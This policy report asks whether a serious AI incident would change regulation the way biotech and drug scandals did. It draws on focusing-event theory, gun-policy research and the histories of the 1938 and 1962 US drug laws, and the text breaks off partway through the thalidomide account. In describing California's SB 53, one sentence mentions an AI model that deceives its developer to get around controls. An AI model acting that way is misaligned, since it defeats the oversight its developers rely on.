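# Would a serious AI incident change regulation as biotech scandals did?

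## The question and the background it needs

Governments often rewrite the rules for a technology after it has visibly hurt people. Biotechnology uses living cells and their genes to make medicines and other products, and deaths and scandals in the field have led to new laws and new powers for regulators in the United States and China. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls such a shock a focusing event, meaning a sudden, uncommon, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Would a serious incident involving artificial intelligence (AI) have the same effect? The question is no longer purely hypothetical, because AI incidents have already changed some rules, and a breach in July 2026 involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

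A serious AI incident could change regulation without making it effective, because lawmakers can respond to a scandal within months without addressing its cause, or pass a strong law that a later legislature underfunds. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore, and that a crisis could bring governments to that point. They also concede that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance". Their evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, all of which crossed borders. Biotechnology allows a closer look at domestic law. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI,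 have each changed their own rules after particular drug and gene scandals, and the American record goes back to 1938, long enough to show which rules lasted.

### Why biotechnology is the comparison

In both fields, science moves faster than regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, tried to allow for this in its guidance on gene editing, *Human Gene Therapy Products Incorporating Human Genome Editing* (2024), by wording the definition to cover technologies that do not exist yet. The uncertainty is even greater for AI. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude and that new capabilities can emerge abruptly.

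Experts in both fields have also regulated themselves. In 1975, before any law required it, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to limit their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. AI developers have adopted if-then commitments, in which a company names a dangerous capability and promises particular safeguards if one of its models reaches it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies publish quite different thresholds, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one.

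That last difficulty is general. When a very sick patient dies in a drug trial, either the disease or the treatment may be to blame, and the doctors and the company running the trial hold the records that would help determine which. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in AI. For most types of incident, developers are almost the only people who can see the danger before it does damage, and they have the least incentive to report it. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, regulators mostly depend on developers' self-reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

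Wilkinson and colleagues blame rivalry between the United States and China for much of the deadlock over AI. They say Washington prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and Beijing cannot accept inspections that would give third parties access to confidential models. Rivalry matters in biotechnology too, since a company can take an early trial to whichever country lets it start sooner. In either field, an official who wants stricter rules has to answer the objection that the other country will not adopt them.

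The comparison has a major weakness. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first satisfy the FDA, so a drug scandal usually strengthens an agency that already exists. Governments, however, mostly lack the staff, computing power and legal authority to examine a private company's AI model themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from their cases that reform after a crisis works best when it can build on existing institutions and expertise. If they are right, lawmakers would find it harder to establish a working rule after an AI incident than after a drug disaster, even if the public were just as angry.

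### Gene therapy, gene editing and permission to run a trial

The FDA's *Information About Self-Administration of Gene Therapy* defines gene therapy as the use of genetic material to change how a gene works, or to alter the biological properties of living cells, to treat disease. The material needs a carrier, called a vector, which is often a virus that scientists have altered so that it delivers the gene without causing its usual illness. The FDA distinguishes treatment inside the body, where the vector goes into the patient, from treatment outside it, where technicians remove some of the patient's cells, modify them and return them.

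Gene editing is more precise than delivering an extra gene because it adds, deletes, alters or replaces DNA at a chosen place in the genome, the full set of a person's DNA. The best-known tool is CRISPR/Cas9, a molecule that scientists can direct to cut DNA at a particular place. The FDA regards any use of CRISPR/Cas9 in humans as gene therapy, so it falls under the same rules.

The FDA's guidance on gene editing covers only somatic cells, the ordinary cells of the body, such as blood or liver cells. A change to these cells affects only the patient and cannot be inherited. An embryo's cells form the whole person, including the eggs or sperm, so that person's children can inherit a change made to the embryo, along with any editing mistakes, without being able to consent beforehand. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos, which is why his work caused a scandal when trials on adult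 patients had not.

Two kinds of body may have to approve an experimental treatment before the first patient receives it. One is the ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board. Its members, usually doctors, scientists and some laypeople, read the study plan, weigh the risks against the likely benefits and check that patients will understand what they are agreeing to. They can refuse the study or demand changes. Many of these committees belong to the hospital or university where the research takes place, so members may be judging their own colleagues' work.

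The other is the national drug regulator. In the United States, anyone who wants to test a gene therapy on people must first submit an investigational new drug application to the FDA, with data from laboratory and animal tests, manufacturing details and the trial plan. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin once an ethics committee has also agreed. Permission to sell the treatment is a separate and much later decision, based on trial results. China has a national drug regulator as well, but the country has also allowed hospitals to start human studies, called investigator-initiated trials, after local review and without the national regulator's approval.

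### Who makes the rules

In the United States the strongest rule is a federal statute, which both houses of Congress must pass and the president normally signs. Congress can create an agency, give it powers, define crimes and set budgets. The FDA works within the powers Congress has given it. Its regulations have the force of law, and it must usually publish a draft and consider public comments before it adopts one. It also publishes guidance on what its officials expect of companies, which is not legally binding.

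The National Institutes of Health (NIH) influence medical research by funding it. They can require a university to report injuries in gene therapy trials as a condition of its grants, but a company that takes no NIH money and works with no NIH-funded institution can ignore the condition. The fifty states license doctors and pass their own laws where federal law allows. In 2025, California passed one such law, SB 53, on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which only a handful of developers make.

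China has a clearer hierarchy of rules. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the constitution first, followed by laws, the State Council's administrative regulations, and the rules of individual ministries. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, passes laws, as does its smaller Standing Committee, which meets more often. The State Council is the central government's cabinet. The Communist Party leads the whole lawmaking process, as the same statute provides.

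In China, only a law can create a crime or set its punishment, and the legislature may not delegate that power to the State Council. A ministry cannot add to anyone's obligations without grounds in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. But a ministry can make rules through a short procedure, in which its leaders decide on a rule at a meeting and its head signs it. A bill before the legislature's Standing Committee normally goes through three sessions, which typically takes six to fourteen months according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature. The committee can vote after one session in an emergency, or when the bill is narrow or amends an existing law and the parties largely agree. Officials who want to react to a scandal at once therefore use a ministry rule, but they have to wait for the legislature if they want to imprison people for a new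 offence.

### Agents, incidents, hazards and crises

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little or no human intervention, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. The agent receives a goal, chooses an action such as running a program or opening a web page, reads the result, and chooses the next action until it finishes or someone stops it. The damage it can do depends heavily on its access, which may include passwords, a bank account or a company's servers. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a failure could grow into a crisis faster than people can respond. A loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system takes harmful actions that its developer or user did not intend and did not stop in time.

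The most useful definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Its report *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. An AI agent deleting a hospital's patient records would be an incident, while an attempt blocked by a permission setting would be a hazard. An incident is serious if, for example, someone dies or critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted.

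*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents more broadly than the OECD does, using a working definition for reporting systems that includes near misses. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which records a discussion among 36 experts in London, lists further disputes over whether deliberate misuse of a working system counts and whether slow social damage such as job losses does. The broad definition is useful for designing a reporting system, since near misses give warning. The OECD's is better for tracing how events change law, because a death draws much more attention than a blocked command. In this report, "incident" on its own therefore means harm that has happened.

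Legal definitions are mostly narrower. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 in most cases require developers to report incidents only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is not reportable until it leads to death, injury or property damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which is reportable even if no one is injured. The statute also uses thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues object that these leave out moderately severe events.

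"Crisis" has no settled definition. The nearest OECD term is "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the way people frame an event determines whether they see an isolated failure or a threat that calls for an exceptional response. A crisis, then, is an event that strains a society's ability to cope and that its leaders also treat as exceptional. Mengesha and colleagues grade the severity of such events as national, global catastrophic or existential. An existential event may leave no government to carry out reforms, which is why there is interest in warning shots, incidents serious enough to show a danger but not so serious that it is too late to respond.

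### Speed, durability and misdirection

Three yardsticks make it possible to compare a drug law of 1938 with an AI rule of 2026.

Speed here means the time from public disclosure of an event to a binding rule. The time from the harm to its disclosure is counted separately. If a trial kills a patient in March, a newspaper reports the death in September and a ministry issues a binding rule the following March, the speed is six months, and the six months between the death and the report are a separate figure. Statutes and regulations count as binding rules, as do funding conditions for those who take the money. Hearings, guidance and company promises do not count.

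A rule is durable if it is still in force, enforced and funded years after the event. A law that orders yearly inspections of every gene therapy laboratory would not be durable if, ten years later, it was still on the books but the agency employed no inspectors.

A reform is misdirected if it doesn't address what caused the harm, or if it neglects a larger risk that the event pointed to. Suppose an AI agent with a stolen password empties customers' bank accounts, and lawmakers respond by requiring labels on AI-written advertisements. Another agent with a stolen password could still do the same thing. This yardstick needs the most judgement, because people often disagree about the cause, and the companies best placed to know it may have reasons to keep quiet.

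This report counts the delay from disclosure because lawmakers and voters cannot react to something they have not heard of. If the count began with the harm, a long delay could mean either that the legislature was slow or that someone hid the facts, and these faults need different remedies. The gap between harm and disclosure can be wide in AI, where, according to the Future Society, incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from a public database and found that the organisations' own monitoring had caught only 24. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases. The database probably misses many problems that companies find and fix in private, so the true share of internal discoveries is probably higher.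 That omission matters less here, because an incident that nobody outside hears of cannot become a focusing event.

Officials may learn of an AI incident before the public does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes it, gives developers two days to tell the authorities about a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The time to a regulatory response is counted only from when the news becomes public.

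Some harms have no such date. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 people a week who use ChatGPT show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. They call this a standing condition, a continuing harm spread thinly over a large population, with no starting date. OpenAI published the estimate on a particular date, but a single death that a newspaper connects to a chatbot is far more likely to reach a legislature as an event.

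## How one event changes policy

Several things have to happen before a disaster leads to a new rule, and many disasters don't lead to one because a step fails. News of the harm has to get out, and reporters and officials have to take it up. People then argue about what caused it. Somebody has to offer a proposal, and a legislature or ministry has to adopt it, usually against opposition. By then the public has often turned to something else, so the rule has to last without its attention.

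### From harm to attention

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book about how problems reach the government's agenda. He used it for almost anything that pushes officials to notice a problem, including a disaster, a powerful symbol or a politician's personal experience. Such a broad definition is hard to test. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which compares the political outcomes of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, gives a stricter one. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a paper Birkland co-wrote, examines the conditions of that definition one by one.

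Birkland uses the term "potential" focusing event for an event that meets several conditions. He calls it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will draw. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. Ordinary road accidents kill thousands of people a year, but no single crash gets the attention of Congress. The event must also do harm or show that future harm is possible. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 released very little radiation, yet federal regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning afterwards. The harm must fall, or be able to fall, on a definable place or a "community of interest", such as the patients of one hospital. Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time. Officials who hear first can prepare an explanation or keep quiet.

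The kind of attention varies too. For *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland counted New York Times stories about earthquakes and hurricanes from January 1990 to October 2002. Of 376 hurricane stories, only 13 appeared when there was no particular hurricane to report. Of 345 earthquake stories, 210 appeared without a particular earthquake, and many of those discussed the chance of a bigger one. When an earthquake did strike, 16 per cent of the stories dealt with mitigation, meaning measures such as stricter building codes that limit the damage next time, compared with 4 per cent for hurricanes.

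A single event can sometimes change policy. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act about seventeen months later, in August 1990. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with ending a long deadlock in Congress. But they also cite research in which single events mostly failed to open a policy window, the short period when a rule can pass. Windows opened when a place or its neighbours had experienced the same problem several times.

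### Competing explanations and ready proposals

Once people are paying attention, they disagree about what went wrong. Kingdon's theory starts from this disagreement. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of policymaking under ambiguity, when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, people could blame the levees, the emergency services or, as some did, poor residents for living below sea level. The first two explanations lead to different laws, and the third leads to none.

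Suddenness can hinder reform at this stage. If officials can plausibly say that nobody saw the event coming, blame shifts from people to chance, and there is less to reform. A clear culprit makes that defence harder. Opponents of reform can also crowd the debate with their own account of the problem, which DeLeo and colleagues give as the reason school shootings attract a great deal of attention but seldom change policy.

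Officials may also have decided what the problem is before an incident happens. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. They often mentioned ethics in general terms, but the events and statistics they cited were overwhelmingly about economic benefits and competition with other countries. An official who thinks of AI that way is likely to find a rival country's breakthrough more alarming than a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition.

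Kingdon described policymaking as three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, people use statistics, evidence about existing programmes or a focusing event to get a bad situation recognised as something the government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists little known to the public revise proposals until a few look technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would vote on them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, interest-group pressure and who is in office. A policy window opens when the three streams come together, which usually requires someone to join them. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They may have promoted a proposal for years before a problem that it seems to solve appears in the news.

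A ready draft matters so much because time is short. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch, and most policy windows close before anyone has used them. A bill that takes two years to write will arrive long after the media coverage has ended. The deadlock before the Exxon Valdez spill probably helped, since Congress had been arguing over oil spill legislation for years and didn't have to start from nothing.

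However, a proposal that predates the event may have little to do with it. In *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), Birkland gives the extreme example of Vice President Dick Cheney and his allies, who used the attacks of September 11, 2001 to press for an invasion of Iraq, a country that had nothing to do with the attacks. After mass shootings, advocates bring out long-standing causes, from mental health spending to criticism of popular culture. Having a proposal ready therefore speeds up reform, but it also makes the reform more likely to address something other than what went wrong.

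### Passage or failure

Kingdon explains how a policy window opens better than he explains the years when policy doesn't change. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats this as the "stability problem" of his framework and addresses it using the work of the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones.

In 1993, Baumgartner and Jones published a single theory of both slow adjustment and abrupt change in policy. Most of the time, they argued, a small circle of officials, legislators and interest groups, which political scientists call a policy monopoly, runs an issue and shares a view of it that keeps outsiders away. The people in charge of pesticides, for example, once saw them as a way to grow more food and ignored the environmental effects. A shock, such as a disaster or an important court ruling, can discredit the shared view. Critics then take the issue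 to another venue, perhaps a different congressional committee or a court, where people see it differently, and policy can change a great deal in a short time before it settles again. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

The height of the barriers to policy change also matters. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, by True, Jones and Baumgartner, ordered sets of policymaking data by institutional friction, the resistance that procedures put between what the public wants and what the government does. Friction explained most of the pattern in the results. It holds back small changes, so pressure builds until a large one breaks through. By that reasoning, a Chinese ministry that can adopt a rule at one meeting should react to more events than the United States Senate, where a minority can block most bills.

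Researchers can test statistically how a shock affects lawmaking by studying American gun policy, because mass shootings happen more or less at random and each state writes its own laws. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, gathered shootings from 1989 to 2014 in which someone killed at least four people, at least three of them with no family or romantic tie to the killer. They left out gang violence and shootings during other crimes. They searched a database of legislation for all fifty states and found 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how lawmaking changed in a state after a shooting with how it changed over the same period in other states. This cancels out any national trend that raised the number of gun bills everywhere.

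In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the state where it happened introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The rise was steeper when more people had died. An extra hour of gun coverage on the national evening news was associated with a 13 per cent increase in bills, but the deadliest shootings also get the most coverage, so the effects of coverage and deaths are hard to separate. Mass shootings caused only 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths in the period studied. By the researchers' rough estimate, each death in a mass shooting led to as many bills as 125 deaths in separate gun murders.

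Luca and colleagues paid eight people to judge from summaries whether each gun law tightened or loosened restrictions, without telling them its state or year. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. The year after a shooting at Santa Fe High School, for instance, Texas expanded a scheme that trains teachers to carry weapons. The researchers found no significant change where Democrats were in control, and no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions. Supporters of gun rights had their own remedy ready and were better organised. Gun control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association, the main gun rights lobby.

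These results are less certain than the ones on bills. The two people who judged each law agreed only about half the time, which left 37 per cent of the laws for the analysis of direction. The estimates for stricter laws are imprecise, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. After shootings that killed ten or more people, stricter laws increased under both parties, though that finding is based on only eleven cases. The method also cannot detect a reaction that was the same across the country. Even so, the sharp difference between the parties suggests that a shock leads to legislative activity and that the party in power decides its direction.

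Some voters disapproved. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings occurred. Legislators may have been able to ignore the loss because a county is a small part of a state. Even when a stricter law passes, local governments may resist it. UCLA Anderson Review reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states have adopted resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

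### After attention moves on

*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972), an article on American concern about the environment, gives the classic account of how public interest in an issue rises and fades. At first, experts worry about a problem but few others notice. Then a dramatic event causes alarm, along with great confidence that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangement that does the damage, as drivers benefit from the cars that cause smog. Interest then declines as some people lose heart, some avoid thinking about the problem and some get bored, and by then another issue is usually competing for their attention. In the last stage, which is long, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest.

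Downs argued that this cycle applies to problems in which a minority suffers, the cause of the suffering benefits the majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is no longer exciting in itself. Many AI harms would meet these conditions, since most people who use a chatbot come to no harm and find it useful. Downs also wrote that the agencies and programmes a government creates at the height of concern almost always survive and often do some good.

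Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, used federal government records to test whether a surge of concern has lasting effects. They listed 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by subject. Nearly every subject had a decade in which activity clearly peaked. In five areas where they could compare the years before and after the peak, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. Much of the later work consisted of replacing existing bodies. The study supports the idea that surges of concern have lasting effects, though Peters and Hogwood concede that reorganisation sometimes changes nothing about the policy.

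A single programme is more fragile. In 1997 FEMA, the federal disaster agency, started Project Impact, which helped communities reduce the damage from future disasters. An earthquake in Washington State in early 2001 did relatively little harm in Seattle, and supporters gave Project Impact some of the credit. The Bush administration closed the programme that year, calling it ineffective, and attempts in Congress to restore $25 million of funding failed. Birkland argues that it was easy to cancel because FEMA's director had set it up on his own initiative, so no order from Congress protected it and few people outside Washington, D.C. fought for it.

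The four theories differ on what follows a shock. Suppose a disaster produces headlines but no law within a year. Downs would say the best chance has probably passed, because the public now understands the cost of fixing the problem. Kingdon would say that this window has closed, but that the draft and the people behind it remain available for the next one. Baumgartner and Jones would expect pressure to keep building behind the same barriers, leading to a bigger change when it comes. If a law does pass, Downs expects the agency to keep working with little public attention, while Baumgartner and Jones expect a new circle of insiders to form around it and defend it. Birkland is more optimistic than Downs about lasting effects. DeLeo and colleagues cite the Oil Pollution Act and the changes in aviation security after September 11 as cases where a shock permanently altered institutions and attitudes.

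### Change without learning

A law can pass quickly and stay in force even if nobody has found out what went wrong. In a review of *Lessons of Disaster*, Reiners (2007) notes that Birkland separates policy change from policy learning, which requires policymakers to take in new information. DeLeo and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of learning: instrumental learning, about which tools work, and social learning, about what the problem is and what causes it. A city that builds a higher levee after a flood may have done the first, while a city that stops building houses on the flood plain has done the second, because it has changed its mind about why floods do damage.

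Birkland sorts official responses to disasters into five patterns, and only one of them involves learning that leads to reform. Sometimes officials change policy at once and investigate little, as Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act, a sweeping security law, within weeks of September 11. Sometimes they publish a report that states the obvious or hides their own mistakes. His example is the White House review of the response to Hurricane Katrina. In other cases there is a proper investigation, but the new policy has nothing to do with its findings. For example, the government created the Department of Homeland Security two days before it set up the commission to investigate the September 11 attacks. Sometimes a careful inquiry leads to no reform because of cost, delay or opposition.

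The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a good example of how one event can change policy. Investigators found that foam had broken off a fuel tank and damaged a wing, and NASA then required closer inspections and steps to prevent such damage. The investigators had identified a specific physical cause, and a single agency could address it. By contrast, Birkland calls reports whose purpose is mostly rhetorical "fantasy learning documents".

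Natural disasters show that a new law can have little effect. After a series of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, Congress wrote mitigation into federal law, most importantly in the Stafford Act of 1988. From then until mid-1996, however, spending on the act's main mitigation programme came to less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief, and the money became available only after a disaster had struck. One study that Birkland cites found that every dollar spent on mitigation brought four dollars in benefits. He explains the low spending by arguing that voters reward a government for relief after a storm but hardly notice damage that was prevented. He concluded that officials had accepted the idea of mitigation but changed their behaviour very little.

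### Shocks that changed little

One objection to much of this literature is that it relies on famous cases in which reform followed. Writers remember the Exxon Valdez spill and the drug disasters behind the American laws of 1938 and 1962 partly because laws followed. Choosing cases this way makes shocks appear to cause reform, whether or not they usually do. Luca and colleagues avoided this problem by including shootings regardless of what legislators did next. They found many more bills but no reliable increase in stricter laws.

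On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. It was one of the five most heavily covered mass shootings in the period that Luca and colleagues studied. The victims were highly sympathetic, the killer's identity was clear, and gun control groups already had proposals, including wider background checks on buyers. In April 2013, a compromise on background checks won 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Connecticut and New York, whose legislatures were more favourable to gun control, tightened their gun laws within months of the shooting. The federal attempt had cleared every step before the vote, but a determined minority had the power to stop it.

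Congress did pass a significant gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and nearly ten years after Sandy Hook. It was narrower than many campaigners wanted. Its passage fits Kingdon's account fairly well, since the proposals and their advocates remained after the policy window closed in 2013. It also fits the finding that repeated events change policy where a single event fails to.

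Covid-19 did far more harm and fits Birkland's definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues compared it with each condition in turn. The pandemic was rare and harmful, but it built up over weeks, affected the whole world, and had health officials working on it before most Americans had heard of it. It still dominated the news and the business of Congress. Between March and August 2020 Congress passed eleven laws in response, the first of them two days after its introduction, and one authorised $2 trillion in relief. The laws paid for testing, treatment and economic support, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes, but none tried to prevent another pandemic.

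Part of the reason was that the emergency had not ended. Members of Congress were working from home and held few votes, and the informal meetings where legislators exchange ideas had largely stopped. Americans also never agreed on where the virus came from, and those who blame a laboratory accident will want stricter rules for virus research, while those who blame a market will want controls on the wild animal trade. The study's figures end in the third quarter of 2020, so they can't show whether policy changed later. In December 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. "Changed little" is therefore too strong for the whole period, but prevention came only after almost three years and received a small fraction of the effort that went into relief.

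Nobody in these studies has measured how much each feature of an event counts, and reform has sometimes happened without all of them. Five features do seem to improve the odds, and they would matter just as much for an AI warning shot:

- visible victims, whom the public can picture as individuals;
- suddenness, so that voters and officials hear the news together and nobody has time to manage it;
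- a clear culprit that a rule can reach, such as a company, a product or a way of working (the Sandy Hook gunman was dead, and people disagreed about what else to blame);
- a ready draft, with advocates who understand it and can explain how it would have prevented the harm;
- weak or divided opposition, especially where a minority can block a bill.

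## Two American drug disasters that became law: 1938 and 1962

Congress already had a drug bill before it when each of the two best-known American drug disasters became public. In 1937 a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and a new food and drug law followed eight and a half months later. In 1962 Americans learned that a sedative called thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, nearly all of them abroad, and Congress changed the law in less than three months. The 1938 law dealt directly with the cause of the deaths, but it is much less clear that the 1962 law dealt with the cause of the injuries.

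### A poison sold as an elixir

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs to work against bacterial infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. According to Global Health NOW's *Elixir Sulfanilamide*, the mixture was 72 per cent solvent and 10 per cent drug. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

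Massengill sent out 633 shipments from early September. On October 11, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients had died, and the association soon issued a warning through newspapers and radio. Many of the victims were children with sore throats, who were in severe pain for one to three weeks. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died.

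Selling a lethal medicine was legal under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which let the FDA act against drugs that were mislabelled or fell short of their declared strength. Massengill's product met its declared strength, but pharmacists reserved the word "elixir" for solutions in alcohol, and this one contained none. The FDA therefore made 25 seizures for misbranding. Nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, checking 20,000 sales slips at one establishment, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the agency would have had no power to seize it.

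Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, said publicly that the law was inadequate. He also named other drugs that were still hurting people, including dinitrophenol, which had killed some users and blinded others. Those injuries had gone on for years without prompting Congress to act. They had happened one at a time, and the whole country had never heard about them at once.

### Five years of bills

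The bill that Congress finally passed began as a 1933 draft. David Cavers, a law professor who helped write the first version, tells its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* and admits he is a biased judge. FDA officials and a few outside lawyers drafted the first version that spring with President Roosevelt's approval. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced it on June 12 and later confessed he had not read all of it.

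Drug makers, food producers and publishers that depended on advertising objected to parts of the bill. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabelled product in many places at once, and in 1935 the Senate sided with them by 44 votes to 29. The next year the bill died because the two houses could not agree on who should police drug advertising. Copeland wanted the FDA to do at least some of that work. The Federal Trade Commission, which already regulated advertising, lobbied hard to keep all of it and won in the House by 190 votes to 70. Apple growers wanted judges to have the power to overrule the government's limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit.

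The Senate passed another version in March 1937. The House had still not acted on it when the first bottles of the elixir went on sale.

### What the deaths changed

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) discusses the usual explanation of laws like the 1938 Act, the "tragedy narrative". In this account, a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public protests, and politicians respond with rules. Its main rival is capture theory, in which industries obtain the regulation that suits them. The legislative record of the 1938 Act fits the tragedy narrative at one important point but poorly elsewhere.

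The deaths clearly produced the section on new drugs. Under the 1933 draft, the FDA would have acted only after a drug had done harm, and Cavers thought a licensing system would have had no chance in Congress. He concedes that the disaster could well have happened even under one of the earlier bills, although the FDA would have had a sounder reason to seize the bottles. After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs, Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky wrote a fuller one, and a House committee put Chapman's text into the main bill.

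Under the new section, a company had to send the government its safety tests, the drug's composition, a description of how the drug was made, and the proposed label. It could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the Secretary of Agriculture, who then oversaw the FDA, refused or extended the wait to as much as 180 days. This addressed the cause of the disaster, since a simple animal test would have shown that the elixir was toxic. The section took effect when Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25, 1938, a year before most of the other provisions.

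The deaths did little to settle the older disputes. In March 1938, five months after the poisonings, Congress left advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. On June 1 the House passed the bill with the apple growers' clause, although the Secretary of Agriculture had warned that the old law would be better than a new one containing it. Negotiators from the two houses then weakened the clause. Most of the rest of the law, including the rules on cosmetics, warning labels and food standards, came from the 1933 draft and the five years of bargaining over it. Ballentine writes that Congress had resolved most of the arguments by 1937, but Cavers's account shows that two of the biggest lasted into 1938.

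The public did not push the bill through either, at least not directly. Newspapers covered the poisonings but hardly mentioned the legislation. By Cavers's count, the New York Times put the bill on its front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Cavers believed that some new law had nearly always been on the way. The disaster probably made it pass sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner.

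Most agencies can only fine a company or seize its goods once a product is on sale. Carpenter (2007) argues in *Reputation and Power* that the power to keep a product off the market gives the FDA far more influence over clinical research, medical practice and sales than its resources would suggest. The company must provide the evidence, and the agency no longer has to search pharmacies for sales slips. For this reason, some people want a similar licence for AI models.

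### Thalidomide and the senator's price bill

The new section prevented a second disaster in the United States. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors there and elsewhere gave it to pregnant women, often for nausea. It caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide. The William S. Merrell Company applied in September 1960 to sell it in the United States under the name Kevadon. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had approved it by then.

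The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, as one of her first assignments. Merrell could start selling after 60 days if she did nothing. She repeatedly judged the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and asked, among other things, for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961, after a German doctor linked thalidomide to malformed babies, the manufacturer withdrew it in Germany. Merrell later gave up its application.

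But the 1938 Act let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors to try out on patients, a practice that American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment* describes as routine. About 20,000 Americans had taken thalidomide in this way by 1962, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

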